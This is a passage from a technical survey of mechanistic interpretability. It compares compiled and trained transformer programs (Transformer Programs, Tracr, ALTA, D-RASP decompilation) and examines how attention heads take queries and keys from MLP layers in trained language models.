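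On the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the correct frequency ranking is [4, 3, 1]. The baseline program returns [4, 4, 1]. Lee and colleagues traced the second place, where a counting head in the first layer follows this rule (other branches omitted):

```
if position in {1, 2}:
    return token == "4"
```

The head therefore outputs 4, the correct count of 4s, at each of the first two answer positions. The classifier multiplies this number by a learned weight for each possible answer and adds the result to the other scores.

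Lee and colleagues also trained a program on more data, with many more ties. This program returns [4, 1, 1] for the same input. They traced a head in it that counts the 3s and correctly outputs 2 at the second position.

| Contribution to the score | Baseline: 3 (correct) | Baseline: 4 | Retrained: 3 (correct) | Retrained: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
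| The count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In both programs, the correct answer is ahead until the classifier adds the count. In the baseline, each 4 in the input lowers the score of answer 3 by 2.146 and that of answer 4 by only 0.361. This makes sense for first place, because 4 is more likely to rank first when there are more 4s. For second place, a large number of 4s should count against 4. The classifier cannot distinguish the two places from the count alone, because it uses the same weights at every position and the head outputs the same number at both. The program would need another variable that combines the count with the position.

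The handwritten program by Weiss and colleagues uses attention to sort the tokens by count, so that each answer position looks up the token whose rank matches that position. This requires an MLP to compute the rank, which attention then uses as the key.

The tables show only what a count adds directly to the final score. Later heads and MLPs may read the same count, so deleting it could also change "everything else". Whole-answer accuracy rose from 16.45 to 57.60 per cent, but this rise doesn't measure the effect of training on ties, because the second figure comes from a soft model and a test set with more ties.

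### Following the edges

A reader can list every MLP-to-attention dependency in a Transformer Program from the code alone. The two frequency programs each have four layers, with 16 heads and 8 MLPs per layer, for a total of 96 components. Each of the 48 heads in layers 2 to 4 has one query and one key, and a reader could search the code to find which of these come from an MLP.

Finding out what these edges contribute is much harder. The programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, and Lee and colleagues explain individual answers but do not recover either ranking method. Both heads they trace for frequency ranking are in the first layer, so neither can depend on an MLP. They do not report how many heads in later layers depend on one.

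Oosterlaar and colleagues had similar trouble with a much shorter program, a sorter of about 300 lines with two layers and four heads. They could follow individual steps in a debugger but could not draw firm conclusions about the larger flow of information, partly, they thought, because they were inexperienced with RASP.

In the wider search over model sizes, a one-layer model also sorted with 100 per cent of test tokens correct, so this score is possible without any MLP-to-attention dependency. That score does not prove that the program sorts every input correctly, since the three-layer sorters in the later audit also had perfect or nearly perfect scores but failed on a few inputs.

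A small domain allows a more systematic test of the edges. An experimenter could replace the MLP output that enters one head's query with a fixed value, run all 335,922 inputs, and record which answers change. Repeating this for every edge would separate the edges that affect the answer from those that exist only because a gate had to select something. Lee and colleagues did not run this test.

### What handwritten programs cost

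Lee and colleagues wrote reference programs by hand to see what the architecture can express. These programs use two layers for reversal, as before, and six for each bracket task. But training six-layer models on the bracket tasks barely helped. The best percentage of entirely correct answers fell from 98.60 to 97.55 on Dyck-1 and rose from 95.75 to 96.50 on Dyck-2.

The program for adding $n$-digit numbers has $n + 2$ layers. A column of digits generates a carry if its sum is 10 or more, blocks one if its sum is 8 or less, and passes on any incoming carry if its sum is 9. In 99 + 01, the units generate a carry and the tens pass it on, so the tens depend on the units. The program moves this information along over $n$ layers. The column a head should read depends only on position, so the carry information can enter the head as a value.

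Lee and colleagues do not claim that $n + 2$ is the minimum, and it probably isn't. Two neighbouring columns together generate, block or pass a carry, just as a single column does, so each layer could double the number of columns covered. The number of layers would then grow only with the logarithm of $n$.

For two-digit numbers, $n + 2$ is four layers, which is within the range of sizes that Lee and colleagues trained. The low score on addition is therefore unlikely to be due to too few layers. The comparison is not exact, because the reference program pads all numbers to the same length, which makes the columns easier to align.

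Frequency ranking needs only two layers but a very large table. Breaking ties requires testing whether one position comes before another, which a match table cannot do directly, so the reference program collects the count and first position of every symbol and looks up the answer. Its table grows roughly as $N^V$, where $N$ is the input length and $V$ is the number of symbols. For $N = 8$ and $V = 6$, $N^V$ is 262,144, and doubling the input length multiplies it by 64.

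The lookup reads all these statistics and the requested place in the ranking at once, whereas an MLP in the original design reads only two variables. The reference program therefore shows that the operations can express the task if the MLPs are large enough, but not that the trained models could have solved it.

### Reruns that disagree

Oosterlaar and colleagues repeated the original experiments with the published model sizes and mostly got slightly higher scores. In *Reproduction Blog*, Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues reran five of the tasks, and their results agree with the original ones except on the double histogram and frequency ranking tasks. The table gives the share of correct tokens in the standard setting of up to eight tokens and eight symbols, where the papers state it.

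| Run of the original method | Double histogram (%) | Frequency ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 98.40 | 75.69 |
| Oosterlaar and colleagues | 99.67 | 82.39 |
| Sochirca and colleagues | 64.11 | 82.07 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | 66.78 | 76.44 |

The gap on the double histogram probably comes from the choice of random start. The first two groups trained five models and kept the one that did best on validation data, while the other two do not describe doing this. The audit by Lee and colleagues also found large differences between starts, with whole-answer scores from 32.0 to 97.5 per cent for the same model size. More data did not help Sochirca and colleagues, whose scores stayed between 63 and 68 per cent with 5,000 to 100,000 examples.

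Lai-Dang and colleagues gained 25 points on this task with Adaptive Transformer Programs, their modified training method. Runs of the unmodified method differ from one another by more than that.

On frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues built their own version of the adaptive method and got the opposite of the published result.

| Frequency ranking, tokens correct | Original method (%) | Adaptive method (%) |
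|---|---|---|
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | 76.44 | 80.80 |
| Lee and colleagues, average of five starts | 81.78 | 64.98 |

Chance differences between starts are unlikely to explain the second row, because the best adaptive model scored 68.91 per cent and the worst ordinary one scored 80.90. But the experiments differed in other ways. Lee and colleagues used four layers with 16 heads and 2 MLPs each, whereas Lai-Dang and colleagues searched over two or three layers with at most 8 heads and 4 MLPs and reported the best setting. The vocabularies, input lengths and amounts of training data also differed, and the scoring of unused positions may have too.

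The published description of the adaptive method can also be implemented in more than one way. The method is meant to move from softmax to sparsemax as the temperature falls, but a formula in the appendix reverses this outside the transition range, giving pure sparsemax at high temperatures and pure softmax at low ones. The listed training settings omit the two temperatures at which the transition starts and ends. Anyone rebuilding the method has to decide how to handle both problems, so the rerun's weak results are better evidence that the gain is fragile than that the original figures are wrong.

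## Extracting a program from an ordinarily trained transformer

The readable models described so far have compiled weights, a restricted architecture, or training that follows a known program. Most transformers have none of these. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training also produces computations that fit into a short program, so they developed a method for recovering programs from trained weights. Earlier evidence was indirect and came from attention patterns and from how well models handled inputs longer than any in their training data.

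### Attention patterns and longer inputs

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, giving each model the number of layers and heads that the handwritten program for its task needs. They reported that learned attention strongly resembled the program's selectors for two tasks: reversal, where only the second head matched, and counting letters in an input with a start marker, which takes a single head.

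For sorting, by contrast, trained models did well with fewer layers than the handwritten program needs. The program needs two because an MLP layer turns a count into a key for the second layer's head. Trained models with two layers averaged 99.8 per cent accuracy, but models with one layer reached 99.0 per cent, or 99.9 per cent with an extra head. The one-layer models spread their attention fairly evenly. Weiss and colleagues concluded that the head counts every letter of the small alphabet, and that the model can then compute the output at each position from the totals. This method doesn't look anything up by count, and a one-layer model has no later head that could use an MLP layer's output.

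They also trained models with an extra loss term that penalised differences between the model's attention patterns and the program's. On the double histogram, sorting and frequency ranking, these models scored above 99 per cent and had attention patterns similar to the programs'. Transformers can therefore learn to match counts with counts when they are trained to reproduce the program's attention patterns, but the result doesn't show that they would do so without the extra loss term.

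Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, linked short programs to length generalisation, which means doing well on inputs longer than those in training. They conjectured that a transformer that writes its answer one token at a time is likely to generalise in this way if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every input length.
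2. The solution is simple, in the sense that someone can write it in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
3. The training data are diverse enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

The introductory example is counting from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. A short program reads the two numbers, adds 1 to the last number written, and stops at the second number. The program works the same way for any length, and models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers also counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100.

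Across a range of tasks, transformers generalised on those with a short RASP-L program and did not on the others. Zhou and colleagues classified the tasks by whether they could write a simple program for each, so a task might count as hard only because nobody had found the right program. They also say that the conjecture predicts a transformer's behaviour but does not describe its weights. They consider it plausible that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data, but left this for later work.

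A trained transformer may not generalise even when a short program solves the task. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, swap the two letters, or reverse the string. The models failed as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. In copying and swapping, their output was mostly correct but ended too early.

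This is weaker evidence against the conjecture than it appears. The RASP programs for copying and swapping change each token in place, but the trained models had to write their answers one token at a time and keep track of their place in a string of repeated letters. The training strings in each experiment also covered only ten lengths, such as 31 to 40, so a rule that stops working after length 40 would have fit the data. The models trained on reversal had one layer, but the handwritten program needs two.

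### What the training data leave open

In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) offer a way to predict which parts of a program the training data do not determine. ALTA is a language and compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr. All layers of a compiled model share weights, so a program can repeat a step as many times as the model has layers.

An ALTA head can only test whether the key equals the query or belongs to a set of values that the query holds. Tracr can put a condition such as "less than" into $W_{QK}$, but ALTA needs a query that lists all the smaller values. The embedding can supply this list for a raw token, but an MLP layer has to write it for a computed value. ALTA therefore makes attention depend on an MLP layer for some conditions that Tracr would build into the head.

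In ALTA, the MLP layer is a list of rules, each with conditions and a result. It needs one hidden unit per rule, whereas Tracr needs one per combination of inputs. An ALTA program that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions has more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of variable values but compiles to fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

For example, a program can compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. At each layer, a position gets the parity from its left neighbour once the neighbour has finished computing it, and an MLP layer combines it with the position's own bit. On "101", the values change as follows.

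| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The final 0 means that the number of 1s is even. The next layer's heads read the MLP's output only as values. Their queries and keys are positions, so the attention patterns in this program don't depend on the MLPs, despite its many layers.

Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change an answer on that set. The training loss measures how well the MLP reproduces the program's steps and penalizes large weights. They prove that the compiled MLP weights of a minimal program are a strict local optimum of this loss when weights change one at a time. If the program is not minimal, the weights are not such an optimum, because the data do not constrain some of them. The theorem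 does not guarantee that training will find the optimum.

The idea was tested on three parity programs, using training strings of up to 20 bits and test strings of 21 to 40 bits. For each program, every variable was recorded before and after each step, and the MLP layer was trained to reproduce the changes.

| Program | What its minimal version can handle |
|---|---|
| Pass the parity along, using absolute positions | Only lengths seen in training |
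| Pass the parity along, using relative positions | Any length |
| Count the 1s, then check whether the total is odd | Longer strings, if they have no more 1s than in training |

The trained models behaved as the table predicts. In the counting program, for instance, no training example uses the rule for a total of 25, so the model gets no training signal for it. Similarly, if an MLP layer wrote queries and a count never occurred in training, training would not determine the address that the layer writes for that count. The experiments did not test this, because Shaw and colleagues compiled the attention weights and trained only the MLP.

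Transformers trained on answers alone behaved like the counting program. Its minimal version has 31 rules, while the version that passes the parity along using relative positions has 7. Training favoured the program that needs the fewest layers over the one with the fewest rules. Zhou and colleagues measure simplicity differently, in a language without loops, so this does not refute their conjecture. But it does show that the prediction depends heavily on the language used to measure simplicity.

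### Rewriting the weights exactly

Huang and colleagues start from the weights, translate the whole transformer into their own RASP dialect, Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), and then remove everything that the answers do not depend on.

A D-RASP program starts with two one-hot variables, `token` and `pos`. A select gives a position $i$ that looks at a position $s$ the score

$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^T A\, v_k(s)$$

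where $v_q$ and $v_k$ are variables and $A$ is a table of scores. An aggregate can add several selects before it applies the softmax. At the end, an operation called `project` turns variables into scores for each possible next token.

Layer normalisation is an obstacle to exact translation, because it divides each variable by a number that depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace this division:

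$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad (x-\bar x)\,\gamma'+\beta$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, and $\gamma'$ is a constant. If the replacement is exact, there is provably a D-RASP program with the same outputs whose tables follow directly from the weights.

In the first layer, the stream at position $i$ is $E\,\text{token}(i) + P\,\text{pos}(i)$, where $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices for tokens and positions. The query and key are each a sum of two terms, so a head's score is a sum of four, one for each way of pairing the query's token or position with the key's token or position. The table that compares tokens with tokens is $E^TQ^TKE$, where $Q$ and $K$ are the head's query and key matrices. It has one row and one column per token, however wide the model is, so a person can read it.

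The exact translation is less readable for MLP layers. It keeps each one as an arbitrary function whose output has as many dimensions as the residual stream, and those dimensions have no labels. If a later select used this output as a query, the query side of its table would be unreadable until someone explained the function.

The full program is also enormous. Each head can copy every variable in the stream, and each copy is a new variable. A layer with $H$ heads therefore multiplies the number of variables by $H+1$, and splitting the MLP layer into one function per input then doubles it. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 at the start to 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. The number of selects grows even faster, since each head needs one for every pair of variables. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string,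 a one-layer model with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

### Pruning and simplifying

Both programs reduce to the same three lines. One aggregate collects each character's frequency, and the model predicts the most frequent character.

To find which lines matter, Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant, which removes its information about the input. Training adjusts the gates, the constants and the multipliers for layer normalisation together. It minimises the difference between the output probabilities of the pruned and original models, plus a penalty for every open gate. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole heads and MLP layers. It then splits the remaining connections into separate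 paths and finally into pairs of queries and keys.

The next step is to explain the remaining MLP functions. Where possible, the method splits a function of several variables into a sum of functions of one variable each. It then tries to replace each function with one from a small library. One candidate leaves the input unchanged, and another, which Huang and colleagues call "harden", puts a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere. If $x$ is the input, $v$ the original output and $f$ the candidate, the method finds the matrix $C$ that makes $C f(x)$ closest to $v$. It moves $C$ into the tables of later operations, so the program only needs $f$. If no candidate works well enough, a person has to inspect which inputs produce which effects.

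The method handles the score tables similarly. The library includes "key equals query" and "key equals query minus 1". If no entry fits a table, the method trains that table towards zeros and whole numbers.

Huang and colleagues consider an extraction successful if the program and the model give the same answer on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Two answers are the same only if they agree at every position that counted in training. They choose the shortest program that passes.

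### Which models yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition, and on 17 formal languages, for which the model must predict which symbols may come next. The models had one, two or four layers, one, two or four heads per layer, and a residual stream of 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. The table covers the model that generalised best for each task.

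| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Yielded a program | Did not generalise | Yielded a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were parity, addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. Huang and colleagues extracted 22 programs, including those from additional models for some tasks.

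For all five languages where the model generalised but yielded no program, extraction failed because the model still needed its original layer normalisation. One was $(aaaa)^*$, strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four. The model for $(aa)^*$, where the length is a multiple of two, did yield a program, so a failed extraction is poor evidence that no short program exists.

Generalisation and extraction agree less closely when the random initialisation varies. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which models can generalise. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 yielded a program, but the two groups only partly overlapped.

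| Task | Generalised | Yielded a program |
|---|---|---|
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Copying backwards | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Copying, each pair of neighbours unique | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The other five tasks had equal totals. At least three models therefore yielded a program without generalising by the 90 per cent standard, and at least three generalised without yielding a program. Generalising and yielding a program are still strongly linked, but not in every model.

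Failure on long inputs only partly explains why some models yield no program. Six models were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest inputs. When Huang and colleagues required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could extract programs from three of them. For the other three, replacing the division in layer normalisation with a constant still left almost no matching answers. These three solved the task at the training lengths in a way the method could not express.

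### Where the MLP outputs go

The paper's main text does not report how often a select uses an MLP layer's output, so the following count comes from the four programs it presents in full.

| Task | MLP function | Used by a select | Used only for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | None | No | No |
| Copying, each token unique | None | No | No |
| Sorting | One | No | Yes |
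| Brackets, depth up to 4 | One | No | Yes |

Attention doesn't depend on an MLP layer in any of the four illustrated programs, and in two of them an MLP function affects only the prediction. We can't tell from four examples how often the dependency occurs across all 22 programs, but one of the four is sorting, and the handwritten sorting program does depend on an MLP layer for its lookup.

In outline, the extracted sorting program reads:

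```
s1 = select(k=token, q=token, op=A)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(new_a1)
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The table $A$ gives the highest score to keys slightly larger than the query. Given 30, 10, 20 and a separator, the model proceeds as follows.

| Last token | What the head favours | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | The smallest number | 10 |
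| 10 | The smallest number above 10 | 20 |
| 20 | The smallest number above 20 | 30 |
| 30 | Nothing in particular | End marker |

The head's output is a mixture. After the 10, it might be mostly 20 with some 30. The MLP function picks the largest entry, or the end marker if no entry stands out. Changing the function's output would change the next token but not the attention pattern that produced the mixture.

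The 20 that the MLP function picks becomes a query only after the model writes it and reads it back as input. The handwritten program has to compute and use its keys in a single pass, but the model writes one token at a time, so it can pass the address through the text.

The same format also makes reversal easier. The handwritten reversal program fills all positions at once and needs the query `length - indices - 1`. The trained model writes its answer after the input, and every token in the input is different. After writing a 6, it can find the 6 in the input and copy the token before it. Huang and colleagues found a program of this kind.

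In the bracket task, "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one, and at most four may be open at once. An aggregate attends evenly to everything so far, including the start marker. After "aaab", the frequencies of the marker, "a" and "b" are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The MLP function permits another "a" if the frequency of "a" minus that of "b" is less than four times the marker's. Here the difference is 2/5, which is less than 4/5, so "a" may follow. "b" may also follow, because there are more a's than b's. After "aaaa", the difference is exactly 4/5, so only "b" may follow. All the input strings are valid and the model predicts at every position, so it never has to look up an earlier error or retrieve a balance from the end.

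The program most likely to contain a learned MLP-to-attention dependency copies strings in which tokens may repeat but pairs of adjacent tokens may not. It uses an elementwise operation to combine three tokens into one variable, but Huang and colleagues do not say in their summary whether a select then uses that variable. Another model for the same task yielded a program with only selects and aggregates, so the task does not require such an operation. A single head can test two tokens at once, as it does for `and`.

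A theorem in the paper suggests that MLP-to-attention dependencies are often avoidable in principle. It covers D-RASP programs that do not use `pos`, round their values to a fixed precision, and restrict their table entries. These programs compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP, the counting language that Jiang and colleagues verify. The proof translates C-RASP back into D-RASP using only even attention. So every lookup in these programs, including one whose query comes from an MLP layer, can be replaced by counting the possible cases separately and using an elementwise operation to choose between them. The replacement may be much longer, so the theorem does not predict which version training will produce.

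### Whether the method favours tidy programs

The extraction method can hide an MLP-to-attention dependency that exists in the network. For example, an MLP layer might read the current token, a number, and write a code for the next number, which a later head uses as its query. The token is one-hot, so a matrix $C$ can reproduce the MLP layer's output exactly. The method tries the "leave unchanged" function first and, because it fits, moves $C$ into the select's table. The printed program then compares `token` with `token` under the condition "key equals query plus 1", with no MLP layer. This describes the algorithm fairly, but not how the network computes it. Counting the network's dependencies would require the pruned graph from before this replacement.

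Other steps also favour simple programs. The method chooses the shortest program above the threshold, and it accepts a simple score table if the match rate stays above 95 per cent of the rate measured after pruning. A program that matched on 92 per cent of inputs could therefore drop to just over 87 per cent. Extracted programs are especially likely to miss rare exceptions. A program could match the model on 90 per cent of a random sample without reproducing the few failures that Lee and colleagues found by running a histogram model on every input.

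Huang and colleagues address the concern about simplification with measurements. The average match was 93 per cent after the first round of pruning and 95 per cent at the end, so the later steps did not reduce it. When they repeated the pruning with different penalties, every successful run for 17 of 21 models kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the published program, and for 10 models all runs gave the same program. The library had limited influence, because it supplied only 34 per cent of the selects and 19 per cent of the MLP functions in the published programs, and people had to interpret the rest.

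These figures are good evidence that the programs reproduce the models' answers and that the results do not depend on one lucky run. They are weaker evidence that the extraction method is unbiased, since a method that always favours the same kind of program would also give stable results. For the most frequent character, pruning ten models produced seven different graphs, but all ten models yielded the same program. Either the models had all learned the same algorithm in different places, or the steps after pruning had removed real differences between them.

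When the method fails on a model that does not generalise, Huang and colleagues treat the failure as a finding about the model, which probably relies on many entangled heuristics. They also accept that the method can miss a short program if layer normalisation matters or the MLP functions do not split. A failed extraction does not by itself show which of these two explanations applies.

A model with a known dependency would be a better test. Researchers could use the attention training of Weiss and colleagues to teach a transformer to look up tokens by their count, which should require an MLP layer to compute the query or key. If the extracted program lacked that step, comparing the graph before and after each stage would show which stage removed it.

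## Comparing the programs with trained language models

Each transformer that Huang and colleagues decompiled had learned one small task, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token of almost any text. Lindner and colleagues group the differences between their compiled models and real ones under expressivity, efficiency and realism.

- **Expressivity:** A RASP program returns one answer, while a language model returns a probability for every possible next token. RASP's attention patterns are also all or nothing.
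- **Efficiency:** Tracr reserves dimensions for each variable in every layer, even if only one step uses it. Real models probably reuse them.
- **Realism:** People designed the weight matrices by hand, and every feature has its own axis.

They think that a better compiler could overcome these limits, but that compiled models will always be simpler than trained ones. Compiled models also differ in two ways that matter for MLP-to-attention dependencies: usually only one component writes a given variable, and no other component takes over if an experimenter removes that component.

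Whether these programs are relevant to trained language models depends on what those models do when an attention head takes its query or key from an MLP layer. Researchers have traced a few such cases.

### MLP outputs as queries and keys

The clearest case is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models). For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when everything else was held at its average value.

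In one task, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP layer writes two numbers at the opening mark. The "quote detector" is positive for both types of mark, and the "quote type classifier" is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is constant, so the head attends to an opening mark of either type and copies the type.

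*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds one neuron in this circuit that fires on double quotes and another that fires on single quotes. If their outputs are $d$ and $s$, the layer could write $d + s$ as the detector and $d - s$ as the classifier.

| Opening mark | $d$ | $s$ | Key, $d+s$ | Value, $d-s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
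| Single | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Replacing the MLP's output on a double-quoted string with its output on a single-quoted one would not reveal the key, because the key would stay at 1 and only the value would change. The head would attend to the same place and copy the wrong quote type. To reveal the key, the donor must be a token that does not open a string. ACDC probably missed the query in the compiled reversal model because its replacement activations also left the query unchanged.

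Dependencies of this kind also occur in GPT-2 small, whose weights are not sparse. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) replaced its MLP layers with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few of their units, called features, active at once. One of their inputs contains the word "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", an attention head attends to the "M" that followed the first "Web" and copies it. The largest contributions to the attention score come from pairs of a "Web" feature in the query and a "previous token was Web" feature in the key. The first two MLP layers write the "Web" features and an earlier attention layer writes the "previous token was Web" features, so only the query depends on MLP layers.

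Another head attends to square brackets regardless of the current token. Its query contains a constant that matches bracket features from the first MLP layer, much as in the string-closing circuit.

| Model | What an MLP layer writes | How a later head uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model | Whether the token opens a string | Key |
| Weight-sparse model | Which quotation mark it contains | Value |
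| GPT-2 small | The token is "Web" | Query |
| GPT-2 small | The token is "M" | Value |
| GPT-2 small | The token is "[" or "]" | Key and value |

Judging by their labels, all five describe the current token. In a compiled model, $W_{QK}$ could compute such a function without an MLP layer. The handwritten programs use MLP layers for harder computations, such as turning an average into a count or subtracting an index from a length. So these cases confirm that trained language models connect MLP layers to queries and keys, but not that they use the connection for the same kind of computation.

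Interpretability researchers often treat the first MLP layer as an extension of the token embedding. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a method for working out what a head does from its weights. The method passes the token embeddings through the first MLP layer before analysing the heads, except in Llama-3.1 70B, where skipping that step gave better results. Including the MLP step is a choice of method and doesn't measure what any query or key depends on.

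More elaborate cases are hard to find. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports an attempt to break down a whole two-layer transformer into features. The analysis recovered the copying behaviour of the "WebM" example but found nothing more interesting that involved transcoder features. The paper attributes this to the model's limited abilities.

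### A count that skips the MLP layer

Gao and colleagues also traced a lookup that depends on a count. The model has to close a Python list with "]", or with "]]" if the list is nested. One head averages over the whole context a signal that marks each "[", and writes the result as a single number. A later head uses this number directly as its query. If the number is large enough, the head's score exceeds that of an attention sink, and the model writes "]]". Otherwise the sink absorbs the attention, serving as a default target like Tracr's marker.

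Tracr would need an MLP layer here because it does not accept numerical queries. The trained head does not need one because it only has to distinguish large from small.

The trained count is also less exact than a program's. In a context of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. In a context of 20 tokens, two brackets average only 0.1, the same as one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists as if they were flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Unmatched brackets in a comment made the sparse model close a flat list with "]]". A long context would not cause this kind of error in Tracr's `selector_width`, because its head ignores tokens that do not match.

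### Own dimensions or shared ones

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked at how much of the residual stream a trained head uses when it attends to a particular token. Their method, ACC++, splits the head's matrix into pairs of directions:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T$$

The attention score is then a sum with one term for each pair, in which $u_k$ reads from the query's position and $v_k$ reads from the key's. ACC++ measures what each earlier component wrote along each direction. It removes these contributions one at a time, starting with the one it estimates is most important, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

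On three tasks in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most of the signals found in this way used a single direction. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also found that a few dimensions were enough for the queries and keys that carry semantic categories in large language models. Tracr's separate dimensions therefore look like a fairly harmless simplification for categories. The main difference for a reader is that a trained model's signals have no labels. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal and tested whether it fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. The description fitted them better for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

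Trained language models can encode counts differently from Tracr, which uses either a one-hot code or a single number. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that occupies a few dimensions, and attention heads transform this curve. The curve resembles the bent code that could explain how the compressed sorting model still worked after `target_pos` changed its form. This example does not by itself establish that an MLP layer supplies a query or key, but it is a good reason not to expect either of Tracr's encodings in a language model.

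Compiled models could also mislead researchers about a tool like ACC++. In the second head of the compiled sorting model, the lookup table contains three matches of equal strength, so three of the $\sigma_k$ are equal and any rotation of the three corresponding directions is equally valid. A method that relies on these directions might therefore give arbitrary results on a compiled model even if it gives sensible ones on a trained model.

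### One writer or several

In the compiled reversal model, MLP 2 alone writes `length - indices - 1`. Two MLP layers contribute to the "Web" query in GPT-2 small, so replacing the output of one would probably leave part of the query in place.

Ge and colleagues give percentages for values only. One feature from the first MLP layer supplies 35.0 per cent of the signal that makes the model repeat the "M", and the next seven features, from several layers, supply another 33.0 per cent. The bracket circuit is more concentrated, with a single feature supplying 104.1 per cent of the "inside square brackets" signal at the first position inside a bracket. The share exceeds 100 per cent because other features subtract from the signal.

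Whole circuits in trained language models are often larger than those in compiled models, but their measured size depends heavily on the method used to find them. For the task of naming the person who receives something, Franco and colleagues found an average of 85 components and 154 connections in GPT-2 small, compared with 205 and 639 using the earlier version of their method. For choosing a pronoun of the right gender in Gemma-2 2B, they found only 8 components and 7 connections with the new method, compared with 121 and 806. Much of the apparent complexity therefore came from the earlier method. Some of it does seem to come from ordinary models themselves, since Gao and colleagues needed circuits about 16 times as large in dense models as in weight-sparse models with the same training loss.

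A compiled head also matches the same features on every input. In GPT-2 small, the same heads name the recipient for "When John and Mary went to the store" and "When Mary and John went to the store", but Ge and colleagues found completely different features in the two circuits. When Mary comes second, the key is a feature for a name that follows "and". When she comes first, the key is instead a feature that marks a likely main topic.

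The small programs could mislead a researcher into expecting one writer and one key in a trained language model. The researcher would then underestimate a dependency spread over two layers, or assume that the mechanism found on one prompt is the mechanism on all of them.

### Sharp and soft matches

A compiled head ignores partial matches when a full match is present, but trained heads seem to take them into account. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks down attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's.

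One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". Two pairs of features contribute to the attention that finds it:

| Feature in the query | Feature in the key |
|---|---|
| "Mary" | Token after "Mary" |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle |

"Mary" contributes little when paired with the aunt-or-uncle feature, so the head adds the results of two separate tests, as a compiled head does for `and`. But a softer head can give some attention to a token that passes only one test. Kamath and colleagues found several other contributions, including a general preference for names. Their features come from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which combines the output of all earlier layers, so these features may or may not come from MLP layers.

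Some heads are also sharp, such as the one that compares nesting depth with an attention sink. It remains untested how sharply heads match the queries and keys that MLP layers write. A list of contributions to the attention score can't show this. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a high score does not guarantee attention, because softmax compares it with the scores of all other keys. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method.

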